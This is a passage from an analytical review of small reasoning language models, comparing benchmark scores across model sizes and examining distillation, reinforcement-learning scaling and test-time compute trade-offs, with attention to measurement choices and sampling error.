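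Parameter count still matters when one developer trains two sizes for the same release. XHToken's *Spark-X2.5-4B*, the page where the Chinese company iFLYTEK publishes the model, also gives scores for a 1.7-billion-parameter version. On the 2026 AIME, the larger model scored 90.7 and the smaller 69.4. On the harder February 2026 HMMT, they scored 81.2 and 48.4. The AIME gap is wider for the K2 Horizon models, which the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI (2026) released through its Institute of Foundation Models (IFM). The larger scored 90.8 on the 2026 test and the smaller 48.5. The larger model's score comes from a third-party database, LLM Reference's *K2 Horizon 3.7B*.

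Models with fewer than a billion parameters are the closest in size to the genome anchor, which has 750 million. Meta's MobileLLM-R1-950M, which scores 15.5 on the 2024 AIME, seemed for a while to be about as small as a useful reasoning model could get. IFM's *K2 Horizon 0.9B GGUF* reports 41.7 on the 2025 AIME and 48.5 on the 2026 AIME for a model of about the same size, distilled from several specialist teachers. But that model does barely better than chance on the graduate science questions in GPQA-Diamond, scoring 27.3% where guessing among the four options would give 25%.

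The sizes in model names are approximate. vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, lists K2 Horizon 3.7B at 5.06 billion parameters and K2 Horizon 0.9B at 1.08 billion, possibly because the names leave out the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. The page for a version of Spark-X2.5-4B converted for on-device use, also titled *Spark-X2.5-4B* (2026), gives 4.11 billion. These differences hardly affect a comparison with a model of 671 billion parameters, but they are large enough to matter in a comparison with the size of the genome.

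### VibeThinker-3B against much larger models

VibeThinker-3B still has the highest 2026 AIME score in the table, although Spark-X2.5-4B and K2 Horizon 3.7B are newer and slightly larger. Xu and colleagues compare VibeThinker-3B with about thirty other models. The next table shows a few of them, with the tests ordered roughly from the smallest gap to the largest. OJBench is a set of competition programming problems.

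| Test | Qwen3.5-4B | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | GLM-5 (744B) | Gemini 3 Pro (size undisclosed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 84.0 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 95.8 | 91.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 62.0 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 85.5 | 87.4 |
| HMMT25 | 73.8 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 97.9 | 97.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 48.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 | 82.5 | 83.1 |
| OJBench | 23.5 | 38.6 | 48.4 | 55.0 | 58.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 76.2 | 70.2 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 91.9 |

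VibeThinker-3B matches a model more than 200 times its size on the AIME. It is also within two points of DeepSeek V3.2 on LiveCodeBench, HMMT25 and IMO-AnswerBench, though further behind GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It also follows instructions well, scoring 93.4 on IFEval and 74.5 on IFBench, which test explicit requirements such as length or format. GLM-5 scores 92.6 and 76.5.

VibeThinker-3B scores 70.2 on GPQA-Diamond, while ten of the eleven open models with more than 100 billion parameters in the report score above 80. Xu and colleagues explain this by proposing that reasoning, unlike knowledge, compresses into few parameters. Other small models score higher, which complicates this explanation a little. Qwen3.5-4B reaches 76.2 and the 14-billion-parameter Phi4-Reasoning-Plus reaches 81.9, so some of VibeThinker-3B's deficit probably comes from starting with a model pretrained for code and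 then specialising in mathematics and programming.

The OJBench result is harder to reconcile with the proposal. Programming problems need little outside knowledge and have answers that a machine can check, so under the proposal a small model should do well on them. But VibeThinker-3B scores 16 points below GLM-5 and 20 points below Gemini 3 Pro on OJBench. The gap with GLM-5 is about the same as on GPQA-Diamond. Whatever role knowledge plays, VibeThinker-3B appears to match the large models on the easier reasoning tests and fall behind on the hardest one.

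Spark-X2.5-4B, from a second developer, shows the same split between mathematics and science, despite its different architecture and pretraining. XHToken compares it with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B. The smaller model leads on all three competition-mathematics tests, by 90.7 to 88.2 on the 2026 AIME, 81.2 to 70.8 on HMMT, and 74.2 to 69.8 on IMO-AnswerBench, but trails by 67.4 to 77.2 on GPQA, a science test.

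### Voting on claims

Xu and colleagues also report higher scores for VibeThinker-3B under a procedure they call Claim-Level Reliability Assessment, or CLR. It changes nothing in the model and spends more computation on each question:

1. The model attempts the problem 32 times.
2. From each attempt it extracts the final answer and five claims on which the solution depends.
3. It then acts as its own verifier and tries to refute or confirm each claim, giving a verdict of 1 or 0.
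4. Each attempt gets a reliability score, which is the fraction of its claims that survived, raised to the fifth power.
5. Attempts with equivalent answers pool their scores, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Raising the fraction of surviving claims to the fifth power sharply reduces the weight of doubtful attempts. An attempt whose five claims all survive counts as 1, one with four surviving claims counts as 0.8⁵ = 0.33, and one with three counts as 0.6⁵ = 0.08. If 20 attempts agree on a wrong answer with three surviving claims each, and 12 agree on the right answer with four each, a majority vote would choose the wrong answer. CLR would choose the right one, which totals 3.9 against 1.6. Checking five short claims also takes far fewer tokens than rereading a whole chain of thought.

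Xu and colleagues ran the full procedure eight times and averaged the results.

| Test | One attempt | With CLR | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 91.4 | 96.7 | 62% |
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 97.1 | 49% |
| HMMT25 | 89.3 | 95.4 | 57% |
| BruMO25 (Brown University's olympiad) | 93.8 | 99.2 | 87% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 80.6 | 18% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 70.2 | 72.9 | 9% |

The last column suggests where the model's errors come from. Voting helps on problems the model usually solves, because correct attempts outnumber the slips, but it does little for problems the model nearly always fails. By this reading, about half or more of the failures on each of the four school and university contests were slips, while most of those on IMO-AnswerBench and GPQA-Diamond came from problems the model could not do, where 31 more attempts rarely helped.

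The report gives no result for an ordinary majority vote over the same 32 attempts, so it doesn't show how much the claims contribute. OpenAI's o1 gained nine points on the AIME from plain voting, and much of the improvement here may also come from voting. The comparison with larger models is also unequal, since CLR uses at least 32 times the tokens of a single attempt and the larger models were scored without it. For this reason, Raschka recommends keeping the 97.1 separate from the ordinary pass@1 figure.

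### The LeetCode contests

AIME problems circulate widely after the exam, so a model may have seen them in training. The 2026 problems were public by early April, about two months before VibeThinker-3B's release. The developers' filter for benchmark overlap checks for matching runs of words, so it can miss reworded or translated problems. The model scored slightly higher on the 2026 AIME than on the 2025 one, which is mild evidence against memorisation because the 2025 problems had circulated for a year longer.

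A test on new problems is more convincing. LeetCode is a website that holds weekly and fortnightly programming contests of four problems each. Xu and colleagues tested the model on eight contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. The model wrote a Python program for each of the 32 problems four separate times, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test on its first submission. Of the 128 programs, 123 (96.1%) passed.

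Some press reports describe this wrongly. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*, for example, reports that the model solved 123 of 128 problems, but the test had 32 problems, with four attempts at each. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so four of them provide much less information than attempts at four different problems. Four of the five failed submissions came in a single contest, in which eight of the 14 models compared, including VibeThinker-3B, passed exactly 12 of 16. This would happen if all eight failed the same problem on every attempt. In that case, VibeThinker-3B solved 31 of the 32 problems at least once.

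GPT-5.3-Codex passed all 128 submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 127, and GPT-5.2 passed 122, one fewer than VibeThinker-3B. GLM-5 passed only 98, which is surprising because it scores higher than VibeThinker-3B on both LiveCodeBench and OJBench. The figures for the other models seem to come from a public leaderboard, which may not have run all of them at their best settings. The contests are therefore good evidence that VibeThinker-3B can solve new programming problems of this difficulty, but only weak evidence that it programs better than the models that scored below it.

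### What a small difference means

Many of the headline comparisons turn on a point or two, and the sampling error on a 30-problem examination can be larger than that. Suppose a model would solve a fraction p of all problems like those on the AIME. Its average on n of them will usually differ from p by about one standard error, which is at most √(p(1 − p) / n). For VibeThinker-3B on the 2026 AIME this gives

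√(0.943 × 0.057 / 30) = √0.00179 ≈ 0.042

or about 4.2 percentage points. Xu and colleagues averaged 64 attempts at each problem, which removes most of the luck in the attempts but none of the luck in which 30 problems the examiners happened to set. The error reaches its maximum if the model always solves some problems and never solves the others. If it had the same 94.3% chance on every problem, 64 attempts at each would reduce the error to about half a point. The true error is somewhere between these two figures.

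When models are tested on the same problems, the choice of problems affects all their scores, so the error in the difference between two scores can be smaller than their separate errors suggest. Even so, the 0.1-point gap between VibeThinker-3B and DeepSeek V3.2 is equivalent to three hundredths of one problem. The nine leading large models for which the report gives a 2026 AIME score range from 89.8 to 95.8, a spread of less than two problems. These scores cannot establish a ranking. IMO-AnswerBench is more informative because it has 400 problems, which reduces the standard error at VibeThinker-3B's level to about 2.1 points. Its two-point gap from DeepSeek V3.2 on that test could easily be chance, but its six-point gap from GLM-5 probably is not.

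The AIME has also become too easy to show much difference between strong models, since a perfect score would be less than six points above VibeThinker-3B's. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 ties with VibeThinker-3B on the AIME but leads it by ten points on OJBench, where both models fail more than half the problems.

Differences in how models are tested can affect scores more than sampling error does. Xu and colleagues took their comparison scores from published reports, leaderboards and official records where they could, and did not run every model under the same conditions. They give Qwen3.5-4B a score of 48.7 on IMO-AnswerBench. XHToken ran the same model itself and obtained 68.5, though it had no obvious reason to inflate a competitor's score. Chance could not produce a 20-point difference on 400 problems. The cause may be how each group marked the answers, which can be complicated expressions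 on this test. For VibeThinker-3B, Xu and colleagues used both a program and a language model to check whether answers were equivalent, because they thought a program alone might be unreliable. If the higher score is right, VibeThinker-3B's lead over Qwen3.5-4B on this test falls from 28 points to 8.

The limit on an answer's length can also change a score greatly. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026), a paper about software for running models, includes a small trial of Qwen3.5-4B on easy and medium problems from LiveCodeBench. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens and the settings the model's developers recommend, it finished only 5 of 20 answers. All 5 were correct, but the model would score 25% if unfinished answers counted as failures. When the software always chose the most probable next token, 16 of the 20 answers ran to the limit, and 11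 of those were repeating a single sentence. Xu and colleagues set no limit below VibeThinker-3B's own maximum. IFM advises allowing K2 Horizon 0.9B at least 32,768 tokens and treats an answer that is cut off as a failure. Scores like those in the first table therefore depend on letting a small model write for as long as it needs.

### Independent tests

Independent tests of all these models under the same conditions would settle many of these doubts. There seem to be no such tests of VibeThinker-3B. MathArena and Epoch AI, which both run their own mathematics tests, appear not to have published results for it. It is also not among the twelve models in *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, a ranking by the company Artificial Analysis based on its own tests. VibeThinker-3B's scores are credible mainly because two other developers have reached about 91 on the 2026 AIME with models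 of similar size.

The ranking covers some of the other models and tests more than contest mathematics. Artificial Analysis combines results from tests that include software engineering, work with professional documents, scientific research tasks and physics into one estimate of general capability. K2 Horizon 3.7B ranks first among models with up to 4 billion parameters, with a score of 242. The best model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* has 33 billion parameters and scores 306.

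Other members of the K2 Horizon family are easier to compare because they come from the same developer and the same release. The 7-billion-parameter version scores 263. A 36-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version scores 281, although it uses only about 4 billion parameters on each token. Apart from attention, it therefore does roughly as much computation per token as the 3.7-billion-parameter model, but it has about ten times as many parameters and scores 39 points higher. The architectures also differ in other ways, so the parameter count may not explain the whole gap. Still, on this broad mixture of tasks, having more stored parameters seems to help a good deal even when computation per token is similar.

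The same rankings list scores for some models with and without reasoning before the answer. With reasoning, Qwen3.5 2B rises from 171 to 177, Qwen3.6 35B from 246 to 261, and Qwen3.8 27B from 262 to 303 at its highest reasoning setting. If long reasoning could substitute for parameters on any task, one might expect the smallest model to gain the most, but here it gains the least. This is only weak evidence, because the three models come from different generations and the newest probably had the best reasoning training.

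### The frontier in late 2026

VibeThinker-3B matches large models that were already some months old when it appeared, including DeepSeek V3.2, which came out about six months earlier, in December 2025. VibeThinker-1.5B matched DeepSeek R1 ten months after R1's release. On competition mathematics, then, small models have recently been six to ten months behind large open ones.

Small reasoning models are much further from the best systems of late 2026, but the tests on which they do well can't show the gap. On the AIME, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could beat VibeThinker-3B by at most six points. Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems whose hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 when the tier launched in July 2025. In September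 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems.

The developers of VibeThinker-3B, Spark-X2.5-4B and K2 Horizon 0.9B give no FrontierMath scores for their models. Results on the hardest tests they do report suggest that these models are far behind the largest systems. VibeThinker-3B fails 61% of the problems on OJBench, and Spark-X2.5-4B answers 12.3% of the questions on HLE, an expert-written examination covering many academic subjects. Small models have caught up with earlier, larger ones on problems for gifted school students, which is an achievement at 3 billion parameters, but nobody has yet shown one doing mathematics at the level of today's largest systems.

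## Experiments that apply the same reasoning training to models of different sizes

On the 2026 AIME, VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3, while the best version of the trillion-parameter Ring-2.5-1T-Zero scored 93.2. We can learn very little from these scores about how the benefit of reasoning training changes with size, because the two models were trained differently. VibeThinker-3B imitated stronger models before it learned from its own attempts. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) started reinforcement learning on a pretrained model and gave it no reasoning to imitate except its own.

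Released models also differ in their pretraining data, the number and difficulty of their training problems, and how much work their developers put into tuning. Developers also tend to publish the runs that went well. To separate the effect of size from these factors, researchers train several sizes of one model family in the same way. Most have used Qwen2.5, which ranges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

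### Three ways to measure a gain

Suppose reasoning training raises a small model's accuracy from 10% to 50% and a large model's from 50% to 90%. Both gain 40 percentage points. Their gains are also equal in log-odds, defined as ln(p / (1 − p)) for an accuracy of p, since the small model goes from −2.2 to 0 and the large one from 0 to 2.2. But the small model's error rate falls by 44%, from 90% to 50%, while the large model's falls by 80%, from 50% to 10%.

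All three measures are reasonable. Points are natural if each extra solved problem is worth the same. Log-odds reflect that going from 90% to 95% is usually harder than going from 50% to 55%. The share of errors removed matters most to someone who has to rely on the answers. A study that reports only one measure can therefore find that large models benefit more, or that size makes no difference, depending on which measure it chose. Whether training raised or lowered a model's score doesn't depend on the measure, so a finding that training hurts small models and helps large ones is safer than a finding that it helps large ones more than small ones.

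### Short and long answers from one teacher

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, ran the most carefully controlled of these distillation experiments. Their teacher was a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that can answer with or without a long chain of thought. They ran it both ways on each prompt to get a short and a long answer from the same model. They then trained Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on either the short answers or the long ones, tuning the learning rate for each size and format.

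The short answers also include reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, a problem about a limit, the short answer works through the steps in 1,417 characters and the long one takes 11,225. The experiment therefore compares brief reasoning with long, exploratory reasoning.

The researchers ran each experiment twice, once with 1.3 million general prompts and once with 300,000 mathematics prompts. This table shows the average score on three open-ended mathematics tests (GSM8K, MATH-500 and the AIME) after training on the general prompts. The last two columns convert the gain into the other measures.

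| Parameters | Trained on short answers | Trained on long answers | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 4.7 | 0.29 | 6% |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 19.6 | 0.89 | 26% |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 15.5 | 0.63 | 26% |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 21.3 | 0.88 | 39% |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 21.1 | 0.94 | 45% |

The 3-billion-parameter model trained on long answers scored slightly higher than the 14-billion-parameter model trained on short ones. Here long reasoning made up for a nearly fivefold difference in size. Both models learned from the same teacher and the same prompts, so differences in those can't explain the result.

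Long answers take more computation both to learn from and to write, so training a small model on them was not an efficient substitute for using a larger model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on short answers scored about the same as a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long ones, but training the smaller model took 1.6 times as much computation. Boizard and colleagues conclude that training a larger model on short answers usually reaches a given score with less computation. Training on long answers became competitive only on open-ended tasks and in models with at least about 7 billion parameters.

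They also conclude that reasoning training becomes more valuable as models grow, and they report the gains in points. How well the table supports this conclusion depends on the measure. The gain jumps between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on every measure, but above that size the points and log-odds show no clear trend, while the share of errors removed rises from 26% to 45%. The evidence is stronger after training on the mathematics prompts, where gains on the same tests rise with size on all three measures. In points, those gains were −5.3, 3.2, 12.0, 14.0 and 14.9 from the smallest model to the largest.

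On two tests of reading comprehension and one of instruction following, by contrast, the gain from long answers to the general prompts fell from 23.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 8.1 at 14 billion. The share of errors removed also fell, from 37% to 24%. Finding an answer in a passage probably needs little exploration, so a larger model may already do most of what it can with a short answer.

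Training on long reasoning about mathematics also worsened performance outside mathematics, most of all in small models. On the same reading and instruction tests, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.8 after training on short answers to the mathematics prompts and 8.2 after training on long ones. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 70.8 after training on short answers and 69.2 after training on long ones.

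Part of the reason may be that a small model learns to write long reasoning before it can use it well. Wrong answers were longer than right ones at every size, by a factor of about 2 at 0.5 billion parameters and 1.5 at 14 billion. The researchers read the small models' longer answers and often found dead ends and restatements of the problem. Cutting long answers off early reduced accuracy in proportion to the computation saved, so some of them must have been on their way to a correct answer.

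### The learnability gap

An earlier experiment gave a more pessimistic picture. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten models on solutions to 7,500 competition-style mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The long solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, and the short ones from an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests, and the differences are calculated from unrounded averages.

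| Model | Trained on long solutions | Trained on short solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 |
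| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 |

In both families, models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did worse with long solutions, and models with 7 billion or more did better. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. The pattern was similar but less clear for teacher size. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 3.5 points higher with a 3-billion-parameter teacher than with a 72-billion-parameter one, while the 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.6 points higher with the larger teacher. Because the differences change sign between small and large models, the finding doesn't depend on how one measures gains.

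The result depends partly on small numbers. Qwen2.5-3B solved one AIME problem (3.3%) after training on long solutions and three (10%) after training on short ones. That two-problem difference accounts for more than two-fifths of the model's 3.1-point average deficit. The Llama deficit at 3 billion parameters is too small to be meaningful. The evidence is stronger at 1.5 billion parameters, where training on long solutions left the model over 10 points lower than training on short ones on both MATH and AMC, another school competition.

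The test settings may also have penalised long reasoning. The researchers had each model always choose the most probable next token and stopped it at about 16,000 tokens. Under almost the same conditions, Qwen3.5-4B usually ran to the limit. If the small models did the same here, some of their failures were unfinished answers. The researchers also switched to LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, for models above 14 billion parameters, so the jump at 32 billion may be partly due to the change of method.

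Li and colleagues suspect that the small models struggled because they lacked mathematical knowledge. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics showed a much smaller gap than the general model of the same size. Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, showed a larger gap. The researchers also found that training changed the probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but" the most. This fits the idea that training on a few thousand long solutions teaches a small model the style of reasoning but little about how to solve the problems.

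### Whether the gap survives later recipes

In Boizard and colleagues' experiments, the gap mostly disappeared on mathematics. With the general prompts, long answers beat short ones on open-ended mathematics at every size, including 0.5 billion parameters. With the mathematics prompts, only the 0.5-billion-parameter model did worse with long answers. At 3 billion parameters, where the earlier study found a deficit of 3.1 points, long answers brought a gain of 12.0 or 15.5 points.

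The amount of data is the most likely explanation. Two passes over 7,500 solutions come to 15,000 examples, whereas the later study used 20 times as many in its mathematics run and nearly 90 times as many in its general one. The later study started from base models, which should have made the gap worse, so the starting models can't explain the improvement. The teacher and the method of marking also differed, so neither study isolates the effect of quantity. Still, the smaller students in the later study seem to have needed more examples or more varied ones. After long-answer training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 43.7 on open-ended mathematics with the general prompts and 39.7 with the specialised ones. From 3 billion parameters upwards, the specialised prompts gave higher scores, even though there were fewer of them.

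*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) still cites the earlier findings that small students learn better from short solutions and deteriorate sharply after training on even a little long data. Both findings are compatible with small models learning well from a lot of long data. VibeThinker-3B may be an example, since it learned from many long chains and has as many parameters as the Qwen model that did worse with long solutions.

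The form of the reasoning may matter as well as its length. In *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025), Qwen2.5 students of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained to imitate ordinary chains of thought from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and averaged 32.9%, 45.7%, 50.9% and 55.6% respectively. These are final scores, not gains, so they show only that larger students ended up better. To look for the learnability gap, the researchers then tried a more complex kind of training data, called Reverse. On average, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained a little and the others lost a little, which doesn't fit the idea that complexity mainly hurts the smallest models. On the two tests where the Reverse data helped, it helped students of every size.

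The practical recommendation to train small models on both short and long solutions has held up. Li and colleagues got their best results at 3 billion parameters by mixing one long solution with every four short ones. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 with this mix, compared with 43.4 with only short solutions and 40.3 with only long ones. Boizard and colleagues found that training on short answers first and then long ones, with a quarter of the answers long, captured most of the benefit of using only long ones. The similar ratios may be a coincidence, but both results suggest that a small model needs to see short solutions before or alongside the long ones.

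### The DeepSeek family and the effect of the starting model

DeepSeek trained its distilled models, which range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, to imitate the same set of about 800,000 R1 outputs, so they seem to offer a test of the effect of size. The smallest scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME, so even a 1.5-billion-parameter model can learn a lot from long chains of thought when it is given enough of them.

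At the large end of DeepSeek's family, more parameters did not bring a higher score. Tang and colleagues report 72.6 for the 32-billion-parameter student, which began as a Qwen model, and 70.0 for the 70-billion-parameter student, which began as a Llama model. When they trained the same two starting models on 100,000 chains of thought from their own trillion-parameter system, the scores rose to 78.4 and 74.5. With both teachers, the choice of starting model mattered more than a doubling of size. The switch from Qwen to Llama could therefore make distillation appear to level off at about 32 billion parameters if DeepSeek's models are plotted by size without separating the two.

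### Reinforcement learning from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

The same questions arise for reinforcement learning, in which a small model has no teacher to copy. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied GRPO to seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, ran each configuration three times, and tracked the error rate L on 500 problems they had set aside. As training compute C grew, the error rate followed

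log L = −k × log C + E

where k and E depend on the size of the model. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the errors by 10^(−k). A larger k means faster learning, and small differences in k matter a great deal. If k were 0.1, halving the errors would take 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much compute. If k were 0.05, it would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much.

They found that k grows with the number of parameters N but levels off:

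k = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

K_max is the limit that k approaches in very large models, and N₀ is the size at which k reaches half of K_max. The increase became much smaller beyond 32 billion parameters. A curve fitted to models with up to 32 billion parameters predicted the 72-billion-parameter model well, and equations of the same form fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Tan and colleagues fit the logarithm of the error rate, which in effect measures the share of errors removed. This favours models that already do well. For a small improvement, the change in ln L equals the change in log-odds multiplied by −p, where p is the model's current accuracy. If one model is at 10% accuracy and another is at 50%, and both are improving equally fast in log-odds, the second will appear to have a k five times as large. Larger Qwen2.5 models start with higher accuracy, so part of the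 rise in k may come from the measure. The measure could also explain part of the levelling off in k, if accuracy rises more slowly with size among the largest models.

The other main result avoids this problem because it compares error rates at equal training compute. Among models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors for the same compute, even though each step used more of it and they could take fewer steps. The 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one early in training, when taking more steps still mattered more than size.

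Models of every size tested, from 0.5 billion parameters upwards, improved in mathematics, so none of them was too small to learn from its own attempts. Programming and science scores barely changed, however, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Training on the same problems up to 25 times worked about as well as training on new ones, so a lack of new problems was not the main constraint.

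GRPO may put small models at some disadvantage in such a comparison. A weaker model fails every attempt on more of the problems and learns nothing from those, so two models trained on the same 50,000 problems don't learn from the same number of them. Tan and colleagues reduced this disadvantage by ordering the problems from easy to hard, though they judged difficulty by how often a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded.

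### Lower ceilings or slower learning

If a small model falls behind during reinforcement learning, it could be learning more slowly or approaching a lower limit on its accuracy. More training can make up for slow learning but not for a lower limit. The equation in the previous section has no such limit. Taken literally, it implies that a model of any size would eventually reach any accuracy below 100%, though the amount of training required might be impractical.

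*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve instead:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. The researchers measured R on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each, and found that this curve fitted more reliably than a power law. A small model could have a low A, a high C_mid, or both.

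*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, summarises this study's comparison of model sizes. A large mixture-of-experts model, labelled 17B×16, needed one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to match an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, and then surpassed it. This result doesn't depend on the choice of measure, because it compares the compute each model needed to reach the same score. But the models differ in both size and architecture, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

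Current experiments probably can't measure a small model's ceiling. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the S-curve usually flattens only late in training, far beyond what most research budgets allow. Before that point, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the S-curve. Both had an average R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit, and in mathematics both gave reliable predictions for up to twice the compute used to fit them. An estimate of A from a short run therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

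### From a hundred billion parameters to a trillion

Tang and colleagues extended the comparison to the largest sizes. They gave the same first stage of reinforcement learning to two mixture-of-experts models. One has 104 billion parameters and uses 7.4 billion on each token, and the other has a trillion and uses 63 billion. Neither had been trained on worked examples from a teacher. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt, averaged over 64 runs.

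| Test | 104B | 1T | Difference in points | Share of the smaller model's errors that the larger avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 71.2 | 89.1 | 17.9 | 62% |
| AIME 2025 | 63.5 | 83.3 | 19.8 | 54% |
| AIME 2026 | 65.3 | 84.2 | 18.9 | 54% |
| HMMT February 2025 | 55.2 | 76.7 | 21.5 | 48% |
| HMMT November 2025 | 54.8 | 75.8 | 21.0 | 46% |
| HMMT February 2026 | 50.3 | 66.2 | 15.9 | 32% |

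The larger model is well ahead on every test, but these scores do not support Tang and colleagues' claim that its lead widens significantly on harder tests. In points, the lead is a little wider on the two 2025 HMMT contests than on the AIME, but it is narrowest on the February 2026 HMMT, where both models score lowest. Measured as a share of errors, the lead shrinks steadily as the tests get harder, and it also shrinks in log-odds. These are final scores, so they include any advantage the larger model had before reinforcement learning began.

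In the same study, a version of the 104-billion-parameter model that had been through distillation scored 86.2 on the 2024 AIME and 78.0 on the 2026 AIME, about 15 and 13 points higher than the version in the table. Reinforcement learning alone had therefore left the model well short of what a model of that size could do. If this is also true of models with a few billion parameters, experiments with a fixed recipe can show how well that recipe works at a small size, but not the best a small model could achieve.

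### Whether there is a minimum size

Within a single model family, larger models nearly always perform better than smaller ones after the same training. The size at which long reasoning starts to beat short reasoning is much less consistent. The table shows the distillation results from the two studies that directly compared long and short reasoning.

| Training prompts | Tests | Sizes at which long answers did worse | Sizes at which long answers did better |
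|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million general | Open-ended mathematics | None | 0.5B to 14B |
| 1.3 million general | Multiple-choice general knowledge | 0.5B, with 1.5B about equal | 3B to 14B |
| 300,000 mathematics | Open-ended mathematics | 0.5B | 1.5B to 14B |
| 300,000 mathematics | Multiple-choice general knowledge | 0.5B to 3B | 7B and 14B |
| 300,000 mathematics | Open-ended reading and instructions | 0.5B to 14B | None |
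| 7,500 mathematics | Five mathematics tests | 0.5B to 3B | 7B to 70B |

The crossover lies anywhere from below 0.5 billion parameters to above 14 billion, depending on the row. These experiments don't suggest a fixed size below which a model can't learn to reason at length. The crossover is lowest when the training data are plentiful and resemble the test. Results for the specialised 1.5-billion-parameter model in the work of Li and colleagues suggest that it also falls when the starting model already knows the subject. Small models seem to need more of this preparation than large ones.

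Training on long answers to mathematics prompts made a 0.5-billion-parameter model worse at mathematics and a 1.5-billion-parameter model slightly better. The genome anchor, with 750 million parameters, falls between these sizes, and none of the experiments comparing sizes trained a model between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. K2 Horizon 0.9B solves almost half of the 2026 AIME, so long reasoning is possible near the anchor's size with enough help from teacher models. However, the DeepSeek and Ring-Zero results show that the teacher and the starting model can affect a score as much as a large change in size.

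## Experiments that match total compute between small and large models

Larger models nearly always score higher than smaller ones after the same training, but they use more computation per token. A fairer comparison lets the small model use more tokens to make up the difference. Some researchers give both models the same computation per question and don't count training. Others match total computation, including pretraining, which leaves the small model much more for answering questions because its training used much less.

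### The exchange factor

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, worked out how large that allowance is. Suppose a small model has N parameters, a large one has M × N, and both pretrain on the same number of tokens, D_pretrain. Over its whole period of use, the large model writes D_inference tokens. Pretraining takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token and inference about 2, so the large model uses a total of

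6MN × D_pretrain + 2MN × D_inference

If the small model writes x times as many tokens, it uses

6N × D_pretrain + 2Nx × D_inference

Setting the two totals equal and dividing by 2N × D_inference gives

x = M + 3(D_pretrain / D_inference)(M − 1)

The first term, M, comes from the small model using less compute per token. The rest comes from its lower training compute, with the difference spread over all the tokens it will ever generate. The table gives x for a large model with 14 times as many parameters as the small one, the ratio used in the experiment.

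| Pretraining tokens for each token written in use | Extra-token factor x at M = 14 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 404 |
| 6.3 (tested) | 258 |
| 1.3 (tested) | 63 |
| 0.1 | 18 |
| 0.045 (tested) | 16 |

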